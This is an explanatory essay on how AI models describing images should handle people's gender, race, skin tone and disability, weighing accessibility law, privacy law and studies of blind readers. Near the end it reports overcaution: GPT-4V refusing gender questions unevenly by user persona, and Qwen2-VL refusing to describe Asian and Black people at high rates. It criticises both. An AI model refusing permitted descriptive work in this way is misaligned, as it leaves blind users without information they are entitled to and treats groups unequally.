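In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments, including public schools and universities, to make their web content meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA, as THE Journal's *Deadline Extended for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026) reports. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadlines by a year, to 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more and to 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts.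 The requirements did not change, but the department signalled that it would review them further, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

None of these texts specifies whether to mention a person's race, gender, age or disability. Under the WCAG test, that depends on why the image is there. If a council publishes a photograph to show that residents opposed a clinic's closure, "a person in a wheelchair speaks at a public meeting" may be enough. If a company publishes a picture of its board to show the board's diversity, a description that omits every sign of it arguably fails the test.

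These duties fall on whoever publishes the page. An assistant that refuses to describe a stranger's face may fail its user, but the refusal does not put its developer in breach of WCAG.

### The photograph in three uses

The speaker at the public meeting has brown skin, short grey hair and a lowered brow, and she uses a wheelchair. In the following cases, her name is Leela Marsh and she lives in the EU.

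A blind newspaper subscriber uploads the photograph and asks what the speaker looks like. The subscriber faces little legal risk, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities and the AI Act does not treat private users as deployers. The company behind the assistant has neither exemption. It can describe Marsh's skin, hair and wheelchair at fairly low risk, but "South Asian" is sensitive data about her, and the subscriber cannot consent on her behalf.

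An exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. The European Data Protection Board does not think that entering a camera's range is enough. But if Marsh calls herself Tamil on a public profile, the exception may cover that word. In that case, the law favours the depicted person's own terms, which blind readers in the interviews also preferred.

Marsh applies for a job, and the employer runs the photograph through software that scores applicants. The employer breaks the emotion ban if the software labels her angry, and the ban on sensitive categories if it infers her race from her face. Bird & Bird's unanswered question applies if the software reports only "brow lowered" and leaves the conclusion to a recruiter.

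The software may estimate her age, but the employer must inform her, and rejecting her because of the estimate could be unlawful age discrimination. Inferring a disability from the wheelchair creates health data under the GDPR, though it is probably not biometric categorisation. EU equality law also protects disabled applicants. High-risk duties will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. These tools remain high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*.

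A city archive uses a model to describe and tag its photographs so that visitors can search them. Tags such as "wheelchair" and "microphone" raise few problems. Filters for skin colour, hair colour or apparent age may count as biometric categorisation, because the Commission's draft classifies police software that sorts footage by similar features that way. If they do, the archive would have to inform the people shown.

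Race tags are riskier. The AI Act's ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, which might cover a photographic collection, though Lilly Tech Systems' *Prohibited practices* describes the exception as narrow. The archive would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, such as a national law on archiving in the public interest. These obstacles don't apply to a portrait from 1890, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act's definition of biometric data covers the dead.

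The archive may be less obliged to write descriptions than the newspaper or the council. The European Accessibility Act exempts archived web content that nobody has updated since June 2025, and the American rule has a similar exception for old material that governments keep only for reference or record-keeping. If the archive adds an "angry" tag anyway, the archive has inferred an emotion from Marsh's face. A security firm that later searches for the word only reads text, which the Commission's draft does not count as biometric data.

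## Weighing access, accuracy and privacy

Where the law leaves a choice, developers have to decide whether an assistant should tell a user that a stranger looks like a woman, has dark skin or seems upset. Equal access is a reason to say more, while accuracy and privacy are reasons to say less. As models make fewer mistakes about people, the concern about accuracy shrinks, but the concern about privacy grows because the models reveal true information about more people.

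### Equal access

Cooper Hewitt presumes that describers should share whatever a sighted person can see. This rests on the premises that sighted people learn a lot about strangers by looking, without asking permission, and that blind people are entitled to comparable information. An interviewee whom Bennett and colleagues call Tracey thought that withholding this information encourages the belief that blind people don't need it or make judgements from it.

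*Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders* (Akter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 128 blind and low-vision people and 136 sighted people in the United States. The blind and low-vision respondents imagined wearing smart glasses that described people at a social gathering, and the sighted respondents imagined being described by such glasses. One blind or low-vision respondent considered it "only fair" to receive this information, since the person opposite could already see and judge them. Almost a third of the sighted respondents also viewed sharing what anyone could see positively.

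An opponent can accept both premises and still object that sighted people see features rather than labels. Someone who looks at Leela Marsh, the speaker at the public meeting, sees brown skin, grey hair and a wheelchair. If they conclude that she is South Asian, they know what they based that on and can change their mind. A blind reader who hears only "South Asian" gets the conclusion without the evidence. On this view, equal access entitles blind readers to visible features but not to categories. The objection goes slightly too far, because sighted people often register a stranger's apparent gender before they notice any particular feature. A list of features leaves out that impression, which "appears to be a woman" would supply.

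People who are entitled to information may not want all of it. The wearers in the survey rated the usefulness of eleven kinds of information from 1 to 5. Behaviour, such as where someone is looking or whether they are free to talk, averaged 3.78, while visual attributes, which included clothes, age, gender and ethnicity, averaged 2.67. Weight and ethnicity were rated least useful, and respondents were also least comfortable receiving them. Some thought weight was private, and others feared that they would prejudge people. These ratings are compatible with the interviews in which blind readers asked for race in news stories, because at a party it matters more who is free to talk.

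### Accuracy and self-definition

Whether someone is a woman, Latina or disabled depends partly on things a photograph doesn't show, such as their ancestry, their medical history and how they understand themselves. If a describer should state only what its evidence supports, it should not assign people to these categories based on their looks.

Mistakes can hurt both the reader and the person depicted. Twenty-four of the wearers surveyed by Akter and colleagues worried about inaccurate information, often because acting on it would embarrass them. A 21-year-old reported that AI had put their age anywhere from 16 to 45. A transgender bystander expected the glasses to get their gender wrong at some point, giving people "more reasons to misgender me".

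Leaving out a person's race, gender or disability can also mislead readers. Six of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed described their own appearance to audiences partly because they believed people assume everyone is white, cisgender and non-disabled unless told otherwise. Another participant favoured "something rather than nothing", even if AI got some people's identities wrong.

This defence of guessing is weakened because wrong guesses affect some people more than others. Someone whose appearance matches what others expect may never be mislabelled, but Tracey expected to have to correct the description of every photo she or he uploaded.

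 Cautious wording reduces the problem without removing it, since a woman may not find "appears to be a man" much kinder than "a man".

### Privacy

Marsh accepted that people at the meeting would see her, and perhaps that the newspaper's readers would too. She didn't agree to a written description that lets strangers find her by searching for a wheelchair, brown skin or an angry face. The privacy argument depends on the difference between being visible and being searchable. The argument also covers facts that a casual viewer would miss, such as those models inferred from ordinary pictures on Reddit.

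Leaving visible details out of a description protects Marsh more when the description would be stored, because alt text and archive tags save every later searcher the trouble of analysing the pictures. When one reader hears an answer and nobody stores it, the description arguably adds nothing to the photograph. Anyone who has the picture can run their own model on it, and image search can compare pictures without written labels, so leaving out words protects Marsh only a little.

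The sighted respondents in the survey by Akter and colleagues were slightly less comfortable sharing their behaviour (3.63 out of 5) than their visual attributes (3.85). Some called their mood or activity private, although anyone nearby could observe it. They rated the reasonableness of a blind person learning their facial expression at only 2.9, while the blind wearers rated its usefulness at 3.5. The two groups therefore disagreed most about the kind of information that blind people valued most. But the sighted respondents considered sharing behaviour slightly more reasonable than sharing visual attributes, so their discomfort did not simply reflect a belief that blind people should go without the information.

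### Three sources of doubt

Hanley and colleagues distinguish three reasons to doubt whether a description should include something.

- **Technical error.** The software may misclassify what is in the image, as when it takes an apple for a pear.
- **The nature of social categories.** Categories such as race and gender have no fixed boundaries, and their meanings change with time and place. Even if the boundaries were fixed, looks would reveal only part of what puts someone in a category.
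- **Relevance to the context.** A true detail may have nothing to do with what the picture is about, or with the relationship between the reader, the depicted person and whoever posted the image.

Their example, a wheelchair, is an easier case than "woman", "young" or "Asian". Software can probably recognise most wheelchairs with high confidence, which limits technical error, and people agree on what a wheelchair is and can identify one by looking. This doesn't settle whether a description should mention the wheelchair. In a report on a clinic's closure, mentioning it may help explain why Marsh is speaking. In a photograph of forty people at a street party, singling out the one wheelchair user draws attention to an inferred disability for no reason.

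In a story about attacks on Asian Americans, by contrast, a victim's ethnicity is plainly relevant, but the victim's face doesn't establish it. Hanley and colleagues want companies to consider separately whether a description is correct, clear and relevant, and not to treat high accuracy as sufficient reason to give one. Even a description that passes all three tests can invade someone's privacy, since Marsh may still object to it.

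### How sure a model should be

For technical error, a simple calculation shows when speaking is better than silence. Suppose a correct statement is worth *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and silence is worth zero. If the statement has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected value of making it is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Speaking beats silence when this is greater than zero, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

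If an error does as much harm as a correct statement does good, the model should speak whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold should rise as errors become more harmful. A threshold *p* implies a ratio of harm to benefit, *c*/*b* = *p*/(1 − *p*), where *c* is the harm of an error and *b* is the benefit of a correct statement. Facebook's usual threshold of about 80% makes sense if an error does four times as much harm as a correct statement does good, because 0.8/0.2 is 4. The 98% it required for a few sensitive concepts implies a ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49.

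Facebook's researchers set a high confidence threshold because blind users might unknowingly repeat a mistake. But treating silence as having zero value favours caution. If silence harms the reader by *s* > 0, as the equal access argument implies, the threshold falls to (*c* − *s*)/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *s* = 1, it drops from 80% to 60%.

A model can also choose a safer statement instead of silence. Suppose "a woman" has a 90% chance of being right, with a benefit of 1 if right and a harm of 4 if wrong. Its expected value is 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. "A person with long hair" is less informative, so give it a benefit of 0.6, but it is 99% certain and an error does a harm of only 1. Its expected value is about 0.58, so it is the better choice even though "a woman" exceeds the 80% threshold. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

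The calculation also combines gains and losses for different people, since the reader usually benefits while the person depicted bears much of the harm from a mistake. Average accuracy can obscure who is harmed. If a model is right about gender 98% of the time, most of its errors may be repeated mistakes about the same transgender and non-binary people.

Changing the threshold can't resolve the objection about categories, because *p* is only the probability of matching the labels that annotators gave to strangers. Raising the threshold from 80% to 98% selects faces on which onlookers agree more, but doesn't reveal how the people pictured identify. For "young", there may be no correct answer, and *p* is undefined if nobody has settled whether 35 is young.

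Relevance causes a different difficulty, because the formula accounts for it only after someone has judged how helpful or harmful a mention would be and set *b* accordingly. If a model is certain that a wheelchair is present, *p* = 1, and under the formula it should mention the wheelchair whenever *b* is positive. If the mention does harm even when it is true, *b* is negative. With *b* = −1 and *c* = 4, the threshold becomes 4/3, or 133%, which no model can reach, so the model should stay silent. Privacy requires the same kind of judgment, because it lowers the value of a correct statement regardless of the model's confidence.

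### Three ways round the conflict

Bennett and colleagues include a photograph of someone with a short mohawk walking down a street with a cane. They suggest a description could begin with "a person with darker skin", the person's name, or "a Black, disabled, non-binary person", which is the person's preferred description. The choice depends on the audience and on what the writer knows. All three openings avoid guessing at identity, but each has a drawback.

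Describing only visible features lets the people in images define themselves and lets readers draw their own conclusions. Hanley and colleagues add that a reader's guess about someone's gender stays private, whereas the person described may see a platform's label.

Whoever chooses which features to describe still steers the reader. The features also interact, so adding "guitar" to "person" and "long hair" may change a reader's guess about gender. Sighted people rely on many subtle cues that they could not list if asked, and a description tends to preserve only the crude ones. Hanley and colleagues were writing about a tool with a fixed vocabulary. Current models can supply far more detail, but they still have to put some details first and leave others out. Describing only visible features also does little for privacy, since "brown skin, grey hair, wheelchair" is enough to find Marsh in an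 archive.

**Naming the person** lets readers use what they already know about them, and might make it unnecessary to describe their looks. But it helps only readers who know the name, and even a close friend may want to hear about a new hair colour. Where naming depends on opt-in face recognition, Hanley and colleagues warn that people who want neither face recognition nor a bad description may feel they have to accept the first to avoid the second.

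Naming also intrudes most on privacy, because a name connects a photograph to everything else on record about the person. Meta's plans for Name Tag, a face recognition feature for its smart glasses, drew strong objections. The feature would have identified either a wearer's connections on Meta's platforms or anyone with a public account there, according to *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026). EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined 63 other organisations in a letter arguing that the plan would harm people "whether they consent" or not. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the feature's code from the glasses' companion app in June 2026, after *WIRED* found it on 50 million phones. None of these objections applies to a model that reads Marsh's name from the card in front of her.

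**Using the depicted person's own words** is the best response to the accuracy argument. A platform could take someone's pronouns from their profile, or the person could write the alt text. But most strangers in photographs haven't provided a description of themselves, and a model would have to recognise a stranger's face to find their profile, which raises the same problems as naming people.

The person may also have chosen those words for a particular audience. Some participants interviewed by Bennett and colleagues had not disclosed their gender publicly and wanted to control who could read which description. Some also feared pressure to disclose, and a platform that came to expect self-descriptions would add to that pressure. The approach therefore works well for people who describe themselves willingly and whose identity the uploader or the page already makes clear.

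### Who is asking, and why

The same description can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Hanley's co-authors, built a theory of privacy on this point, called contextual integrity. She defines privacy as the flow of information in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models protect personal information, lists five things to consider when judging a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it is passed on.

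If an organiser tells the hall's staff that Marsh uses a wheelchair, so that they can put out a ramp, the flow of information fits the setting. If an archive passes the same, equally accurate statement to an insurer that is deciding what to charge her, the flow breaks the norms under which she appeared in public. *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes from the theory that a system should work out how much information is enough for the purpose. A blind user who asks whether anyone is looking at them needs to know about gaze and distance, not ethnicity.

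The theory works less well where people disagree about the norms or the norms are unfair. Half the respondents in the survey by Akter and colleagues considered glasses that also described people behind the wearer. Sighted respondents were less comfortable with these glasses detecting whether they were looking at the wearer. The blind and low-vision respondents saw no such difference, and one pointed out that a sighted person can get the information with "a simple turn of the head". A norm based on what sighted people find natural may simply reflect that they have never needed the glasses.

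Models also apply such norms unreliably. *IDP-Bench* cites a 2024 study by Cheng and others, in which language models could grasp a context but struggled when it changed or when several topics mixed. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) reports that a model may reveal too much or too little about where a photograph was taken unless developers steer it. That work concerns places, but describing people's appearance requires a similar judgement.

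A model also has to rely on what users tell it about themselves. It can't check a claim like "I'm blind", which a liar can easily type. The threshold formula helps here if *p* is the probability that the claim is true. Falsely claiming to be blind to learn a stranger's eye colour does almost no harm, so the model can answer on weak evidence. If naming a stranger to a stalker does 999 times as much harm as naming them to an honest user does good, the model would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the user is honest, and it can't get that certainty from a sentence in a chat.

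A user's stated purpose is more credible when it gives the model a reason for caution. Someone who writes "I'm deciding which of these applicants to interview" has little reason to invent it, so the model can safely become more cautious. Where a developer deploys the model is stronger evidence than a user's claim, since an app for blind people probably has mostly blind users. But a sighted person may be able to install the app too, and requiring proof of blindness would force users to disclose health information to learn what others can see by looking.

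Bystanders disagree on whether blind users deserve special treatment. In interviews for *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), 12 of 16 blind and low-vision people were more tolerant of other people's cameras when the user was disabled. The other four said disability made no difference, and one of them noted that blind people also use cameras for purposes unrelated to access. An earlier study by Ahmed and others, cited by Akter and colleagues, found that sighted bystanders would share more with blind camera wearers than with sighted ones, but only "up to a limit".

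An exception for accessibility can also serve as cover for broader use. *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* (Hill, Huang and Isaac, 2026) describes a company document that proposed releasing Name Tag first to people at a conference for the blind, then to the general public. Meta did not carry out the conference launch. Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accuses the company of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" and distinguishes tools that describe a face from tools that identify the person. Blind passers-by would be among those exposed, since they can't see the small light that shows the glasses are recording.

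Most questions about a single photograph don't need separate rules for blind and sighted users. Under the equal access argument, a blind user is entitled to know what a sighted stranger could see, and giving a sighted user the same answer tells them little they don't already know. Nobody is entitled on this basis to the name of an unknown passer-by, because a sighted stranger wouldn't know it either. Famous people are an exception, because many sighted users would recognise them.

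The model should volunteer more to a blind user than to a sighted one, since a blind user may not know to ask about Marsh's wheelchair. It can take the user's word that they are blind, because a false claim would only make the description longer.

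## Setting the rule for gender and race

The evidence supports similar defaults for gender and race. A model should use the words that the depicted person, the user or the page supplies, and otherwise describe visible features. It should state a person's apparent gender or race only when the reader asks or when the picture makes little sense without it. The rule for race should be stricter, because observers agree less about race than about gender and racial categories differ between countries.

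### How well software judges gender

A photograph can show hair, clothes or a beard, but not how someone understands their own gender. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured how often commercial face analysis services matched people's own descriptions of their gender. They ran 2,450 public Instagram photographs through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. The people who posted the photographs had tagged each one with one of seven genders, and there were 350 photographs for each tag.

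| Tag on the photograph | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Woman | 98.3% |
| Man | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% |
| Agender, genderqueer or non-binary | 0% |

The zero was inevitable because the services could answer only male or female. Every photograph showed one clear face, so poor visibility does not explain the lower scores for transgender people. Amazon's service did worst on trans men, at 61.7%. People who tag a photograph "trans man" may not be typical of trans men, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

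Skin colour also affected how accurately the services of that period judged gender. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial services misjudged the gender of up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of light-skinned men.

Some critics objected to automatic gender recognition itself as well as to its errors. Keyes reviewed the academic literature and argued that the technology inherently excludes trans people because it relies on physical characteristics. Hamidi and others interviewed transgender people, who all worried about how it might affect their safety, liberty and emotional wellbeing. Scheuerman and colleagues note that some of those interviewees also thought a correct label could be affirming. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) describes the harm as being gendered involuntarily. Better accuracy doesn't remove that harm, since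 even a correct label can be unwelcome to someone who didn't ask for one.

More recent models generally do well when the choice is between male and female. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four of them on two versions of Casual Conversations, a video dataset that researchers use to test systems for bias. On the first version, whose participants had stated their own gender, all four models were right 95.4 to 98.8% of the time. On the second, three models scored 94.4 to 97.5%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 48.8%, no better than chance.

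These tests offered no third answer, so they do not show how the models treat non-binary people. In *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, Glazko and Mankoff (2025) gave three description tools a photograph of a non-binary person in a gender-neutral suit, and the tools mostly described a woman.

Adding "non-binary" to the list of answers doesn't solve this. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a model that had this option used it for 332 of about 5.7 million people in generated images. The model could also answer "unclear". The researchers inspected a sample of images in which the model could not recognise anyone's gender, and saw people who were hidden, blurred or tiny, along with infants and isolated body parts. So an "unclear" option doesn't catch people whose gender differs from how they look.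 A model shouldn't try to spot non-binary people either, because being non-binary has no particular look.

The option is still useful when the person is hard to see. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models were accurate when gender was visually clear but tended to guess "male" when it was not. They asked one model to list its cues before guessing the gender of a faceless florist. Its response included that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not gender-specific, and its final answer was "male".

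### Four wordings for gender

The description "a woman" is short, familiar and usually right. When it is wrong, it contradicts how the person would describe themselves, and these errors mostly affect transgender and non-binary people.

The description "a person who appears to be a woman" gives a blind reader the same impression a sighted person gets at a glance. But a model should hedge for everyone or for no one, because writing "a man" for one person and "appears to be a woman" for the next casts doubt on the second person's gender.

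Nearly all the blind readers whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred descriptions like "a person with long hair and a skirt". Scheuerman's team also wanted companies to replace gender labels with specific ones such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019).

Physical descriptions that don't mention gender can still suggest one. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) gathered 316 phrases, such as "a chiseled jawline" and "an hourglass figure", from language models, novels and people describing photographs. They asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each attribute. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender. For 53% of the phrases, ratings were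 significantly higher for one gender than for the other two.

Phrases that people wrote while looking at photographs usually had a weak association with women if they had a strong one with men (a correlation of −0.61). For phrases from novels, the two associations had a weak positive correlation (0.27). The features that people mention unprompted may therefore be among the most revealing of gender. Wan and colleagues presented each phrase alone, so they did not measure what readers conclude from a whole description. Readers may be less sure of a person's gender when the same paragraph mentions a jawline, a skirt and a deep voice.

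Even so, a reader who concludes "woman" from "long hair and a skirt" knows what the conclusion rests on.

**"A person"** is the label least likely to be wrong, but it also gives the least information and can disappoint the people it is meant to protect. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants judged texts that ChatGPT had written about a woman, a man, a non-binary person and a "person". Some liked the neutrality of the "person" version, while others felt it left non-binary people out. Those texts were about invented people, not photographs, but some trans and non-binary blind readers interviewed by Bennett and colleagues also wanted image descriptions to state their gender correctly.

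### Pronouns and grammar

A description that uses a neutral noun such as "the person" still assigns a gender if the next sentence begins with "she". "They" works for one person but becomes confusing in a group. In "The person hands the child a book, and they smile", either or both could be smiling. Repeating "the person" or using a detail such as "the cyclist" avoids the confusion. "They" is also wrong for a trans woman whose profile lists her pronoun as "she", and she may take it as a refusal to accept her gender.

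Other languages can make it easier or harder to leave gender open. Finnish and Turkish use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a description can easily omit gender, but software that translates it into English may guess one. In Spanish, "persona" is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, so "una persona sentada" (a seated person) doesn't reveal gender, whereas "un enfermero" is a male nurse and "una enfermera" a female one. A Spanish description can therefore stay neutral by keeping "persona" as its subject and describing the uniform. Hebrew has separate masculine and feminine words for "you", so a model that answers a user about their own picture has to choose one, rephrase or ask.

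A rule written for English therefore needs a version for each language. Models may follow some versions less reliably than others, since research cited by Wan and colleagues found that models produce gender-neutral language inconsistently.

### How far people agree on race

"Race" can refer to skin tone, ancestry, the category onlookers perceive, or the category the person uses for themselves. Of these, a photograph records only skin tone, and only roughly.

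Software agrees with human observers less often on race than on gender. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 face photographs sorted into seven racial groups. The model matched observers' gender labels in 95.8% of cases and their race labels in 81.1%. Some of the gap arises because choosing among seven answers is harder than choosing between two. Both figures measure agreement with observers rather than with the people pictured.

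Observers also disagree with each other, as did the two who labelled web images for Girrbach and colleagues. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) cites research showing that observers agree less about people who are neither white nor Black, and that how observers identify themselves affects how they classify others.

Khan and Fu tested whether the same racial labels mean the same thing in different datasets. They trained a separate classifier on each of four datasets that sort faces into Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. Each classifier learned to label faces the way the people who labelled its dataset had. Khan and Fu then ran all the classifiers on the same faces and compared the results.

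The classifiers differed substantially, and some categories were much less consistent than others. The classifiers agreed most on people who fit a stereotype. For example, among people annotators labelled white, those with blond hair were the most likely to get the same label from every classifier. Some ethnic groups fell outside the category their geography would suggest.

This result weakens the case for letting a model state someone's race whenever it is very confident. If confidence is highest for stereotypical faces, the model would state race only for people who fit the stereotype. The people it described as white would be mostly blond, for example, and readers wouldn't learn how varied each group looks.

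The categories also depend on the country. Khan and Fu trace the common four-way scheme partly to the US census. The scheme has no category for indigenous Americans, no obvious one for people from the Middle East or North Africa, and no way to record mixed ancestry. People in northeast India are South Asian by geography, but many onlookers would call some of them East Asian. The word "Asian" usually suggests South Asian in Britain and often suggests East Asian in the United States. The builders of face databases have rarely dealt with such problems. Khan and Fu report that *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, a survey of these databases by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, found racial categories that were undefined or only loosely defined.

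Models vary widely in how accurately they guess where someone comes from. Elobaid asked four models to pick a person's country from the seven in the second version of Casual Conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.2% of the time, and the others were right between 17.5% and 38.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Even a correct guess does not establish ancestry, since people of many ancestries live in each country.

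### What skin tone scales offer

People need a shared way to describe skin tone instead of race. Dermatologists long used the Fitzpatrick scale, whose types reflect how easily skin burns. It began with four types, and its designers later added two darker ones. Critics still consider it skewed towards light skin.

Ellis Monk, a Harvard researcher of social perception and inequality, designed a scale of ten skin tones. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-wrote, tested how consistently people use it. The team had 19 people photographed in different light and poses within four hours, so that tanning could not change anyone's skin tone between pictures. Monk assigned each person a reference tone.

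Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States then rated well-lit pictures, and about a week later rated pictures of the same people in difficult light. Photographers within each country agreed well in both conditions. The two countries differed significantly on three images, where the photographers in India tended to choose lighter tones (3 to 5) than those in the United States (5 to 7). Some of those differences could be chance, because there were so few raters and each image was tested separately. But a larger study with trained crowdworkers in five regions also found systematic regional differences. Schumann and colleagues recommend using annotators from several places and collecting more ratings per image.

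Lighting affects software that measures colour directly, because shade or a warm lamp changes the pixels but not the person's skin. People can partly correct for this. The crowdworkers' consensus stayed close to Monk's ratings even in poor light. Some models do this much less well. Elobaid counted an answer as correct if it fell within one step of the right Fitzpatrick type. Gemini scored 88 to 90% and the other three models scored 43 to 54%. If all six types were equally common in the test, a model that always answered "type III" would score 50%.

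A skin-tone scale is more useful for checking a model than for describing a person to readers. Most people don't know what "Monk tone 7" means, and it implies more precision than a single photograph can support. In a description, "light", "medium brown" or "dark brown" is enough, with a note such as "in dim light" where the lighting matters.

### Does "dark-skinned" avoid the problem?

"Dark-skinned" avoids a false claim about ancestry, because it can accurately describe Tamil, Nigerian and Aboriginal Australian people. But readers can still infer a race from it. An American who hears "a dark-skinned man" may well think "Black", much as "chiseled jawline" suggests a man.

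A model that uses "dark-skinned" as a polite substitute for "Black" is still inferring race, but the wording hides it. Schumann and colleagues cite evidence that the race an observer infers can change the skin tone they perceive. A model could learn the same habit from its annotators and call a man "dark-skinned" because of his features or hair, even if his skin is no darker than that of the Italian beside him. Developers can test for this by comparing the model's wording for people with the same skin tone and different apparent races.

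Colour words have drawbacks too. Some blind readers worried about colourism, and "darker skin" implies a comparison with an unstated norm, usually a white person. "Dark brown skin" is better because it names a colour without making that comparison. It still doesn't convey what being called Black would mean to the person, which for many people has more to do with community and history than colour.

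### Five test cases

The table applies four rules to five invented photographs. In each case the model looks only at the image.

| Photograph | State the identity | State the appearance | Describe features | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger at a bus stop | "A Latina woman" | "Someone who appears to be a Latina woman" | "A person with brown skin, long black hair and a skirt" | "A person" |
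| A civil rights march | "Black marchers" | "Marchers, most of whom appear to be Black" | "Marchers, most with brown skin" | "Marchers" |
| A speaker whose online biography says they are non-binary | "A white woman" | "Someone who appears to be a white woman" | "A person with pale skin, short hair and earrings" | "A person" |
| A trans woman asking how she looks | "You are a man" | "You might look like a man to some people" | "You have shoulder-length hair, a square jaw and a green dress" | "I can't comment on gender" |
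| Five colleagues, one of them not white | "Five colleagues, including a Black woman" | "Five colleagues, one of whom appears to be a Black woman" | "Five colleagues, one with dark brown skin" | "Five colleagues" |

In the row about the stranger, "Latina" is the least reliable word, because it concerns ancestry and culture, and people who identify as Latina vary widely in appearance. Adding "appears to be" barely helps, since onlookers would disagree about who looks Latina. "Appears to be a woman" is much safer. "A person" gives a blind reader less information than anyone at the bus stop would have, although it may be enough if the photograph is mainly about the bus.

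If a description of the march leaves out race, a reader could miss who was demanding rights. "Most with brown skin" sounds evasive for the same reason. The model should not state an identity for everyone if it has only looked at a crowd, but a caption or a banner often supplies the missing evidence. Without either, "most of whom appear to be Black" gives readers the information they need. Describing most of a crowd this way also does less harm to any one person than labeling them individually.

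If a speaker's biography says they are non-binary, describing them as "a white woman" is false. "Appears to be a white woman" may accurately describe what onlookers think, but it is a poor answer once the model has the biography, because it puts strangers' impressions above the speaker's own statement. Describing visible features and saying "a person" avoids the error but omits something the speaker chose to publish. The best description uses the speaker's name and "they", as the biography does, and includes "non-binary" if it matters to the talk. If a user mentions the speaker's gender privately, the model can use it in that conversation but should not put it in alt text.

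When a blind woman asks about a picture of herself, most of the objection to answering disappears because she is the person depicted. Refusing denies her information that a sighted woman would get from a mirror. Telling her she is a man is false and cruel. If she wants to know how strangers may see her, the model can honestly say which features people might associate with men or women, without judging her gender. If she only wants to know whether the dress fits, the model has no reason to mention gender.

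Older models handled questions about gender unevenly. *Refusal as Silence* (2024) gave GPT-4V different personas and asked it to classify the gender of people in photographs. The model refused 39.7% of the time with a Black transgender persona and 25.4% with a Hispanic non-binary one. Refusals should depend on the question, not on who is asking. *Fairness through Feedback* treats gender as self-identified and proposes letting people correct the system. This approach suits gender well because the person who knows the answer is in the conversation.

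**The colleagues.** The first three descriptions single out one person without saying that the other four are white, as human caption writers also tend to do. A description should mention everyone's skin colour or nobody's. If a company publishes the picture to show who works there, the description should mention it for all five. To tell a reader which one is Amara, "second from the left, in the yellow jacket" works better than her skin colour, provided that the page or the user has identified her.

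Leaving attributes out can also treat groups unequally. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused when asked about people from five apparent racial groups. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, mostly with a statement that nobody should judge by appearance. Both rates are far too high for a tool that describes people, and readers would learn less about Asian people because of the difference. Qwen2-VL is an old model, but training any model to be cautious could produce the same gap.

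### The default for gender

In published alt text, a model should write "person", or a role that is clear from the picture, and add the features that matter to the image. In conversation, when a user asks about someone's gender or what they look like, the model should say what gender the person appears to be. Unlike published alt text, the answer goes to one reader, who can ask what it is based on.

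The main exception is that the model should use a person's gender or pronouns when the user, a caption or a profile linked to the picture gives them, even if the person's appearance suggests otherwise. It may also state apparent gender in alt text when gender is the point of the picture, as in a photograph of an all-male panel. When clothing or distance hides the person, the model should say that it can't tell their gender, even if the user asks for a guess.

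Accessibility advocates can fairly object that this default withholds from alt text something sighted people notice immediately. The findings by Wan and colleagues strengthen this objection, because if many features already suggest a gender, the rule only makes that suggestion less clear. Critics of gender recognition, such as Keyes and Hamidi, could object that "appears to be a woman" still genders someone who never agreed to it. The default has some of both problems. It would be hard to defend if a larger survey of blind readers found that most wanted apparent gender in every description.

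### The default for race

A model should not infer anyone's ancestry or ethnicity from their looks. When a user asks what someone looks like, the model should describe skin tone in plain colour words, along with hair and other features. It should also give the person's apparent gender but not their apparent race, because onlookers agree much less about race than about gender. In alt text, it should mention skin tone only when it matters to the picture, and then for everyone whose skin is clearly visible.

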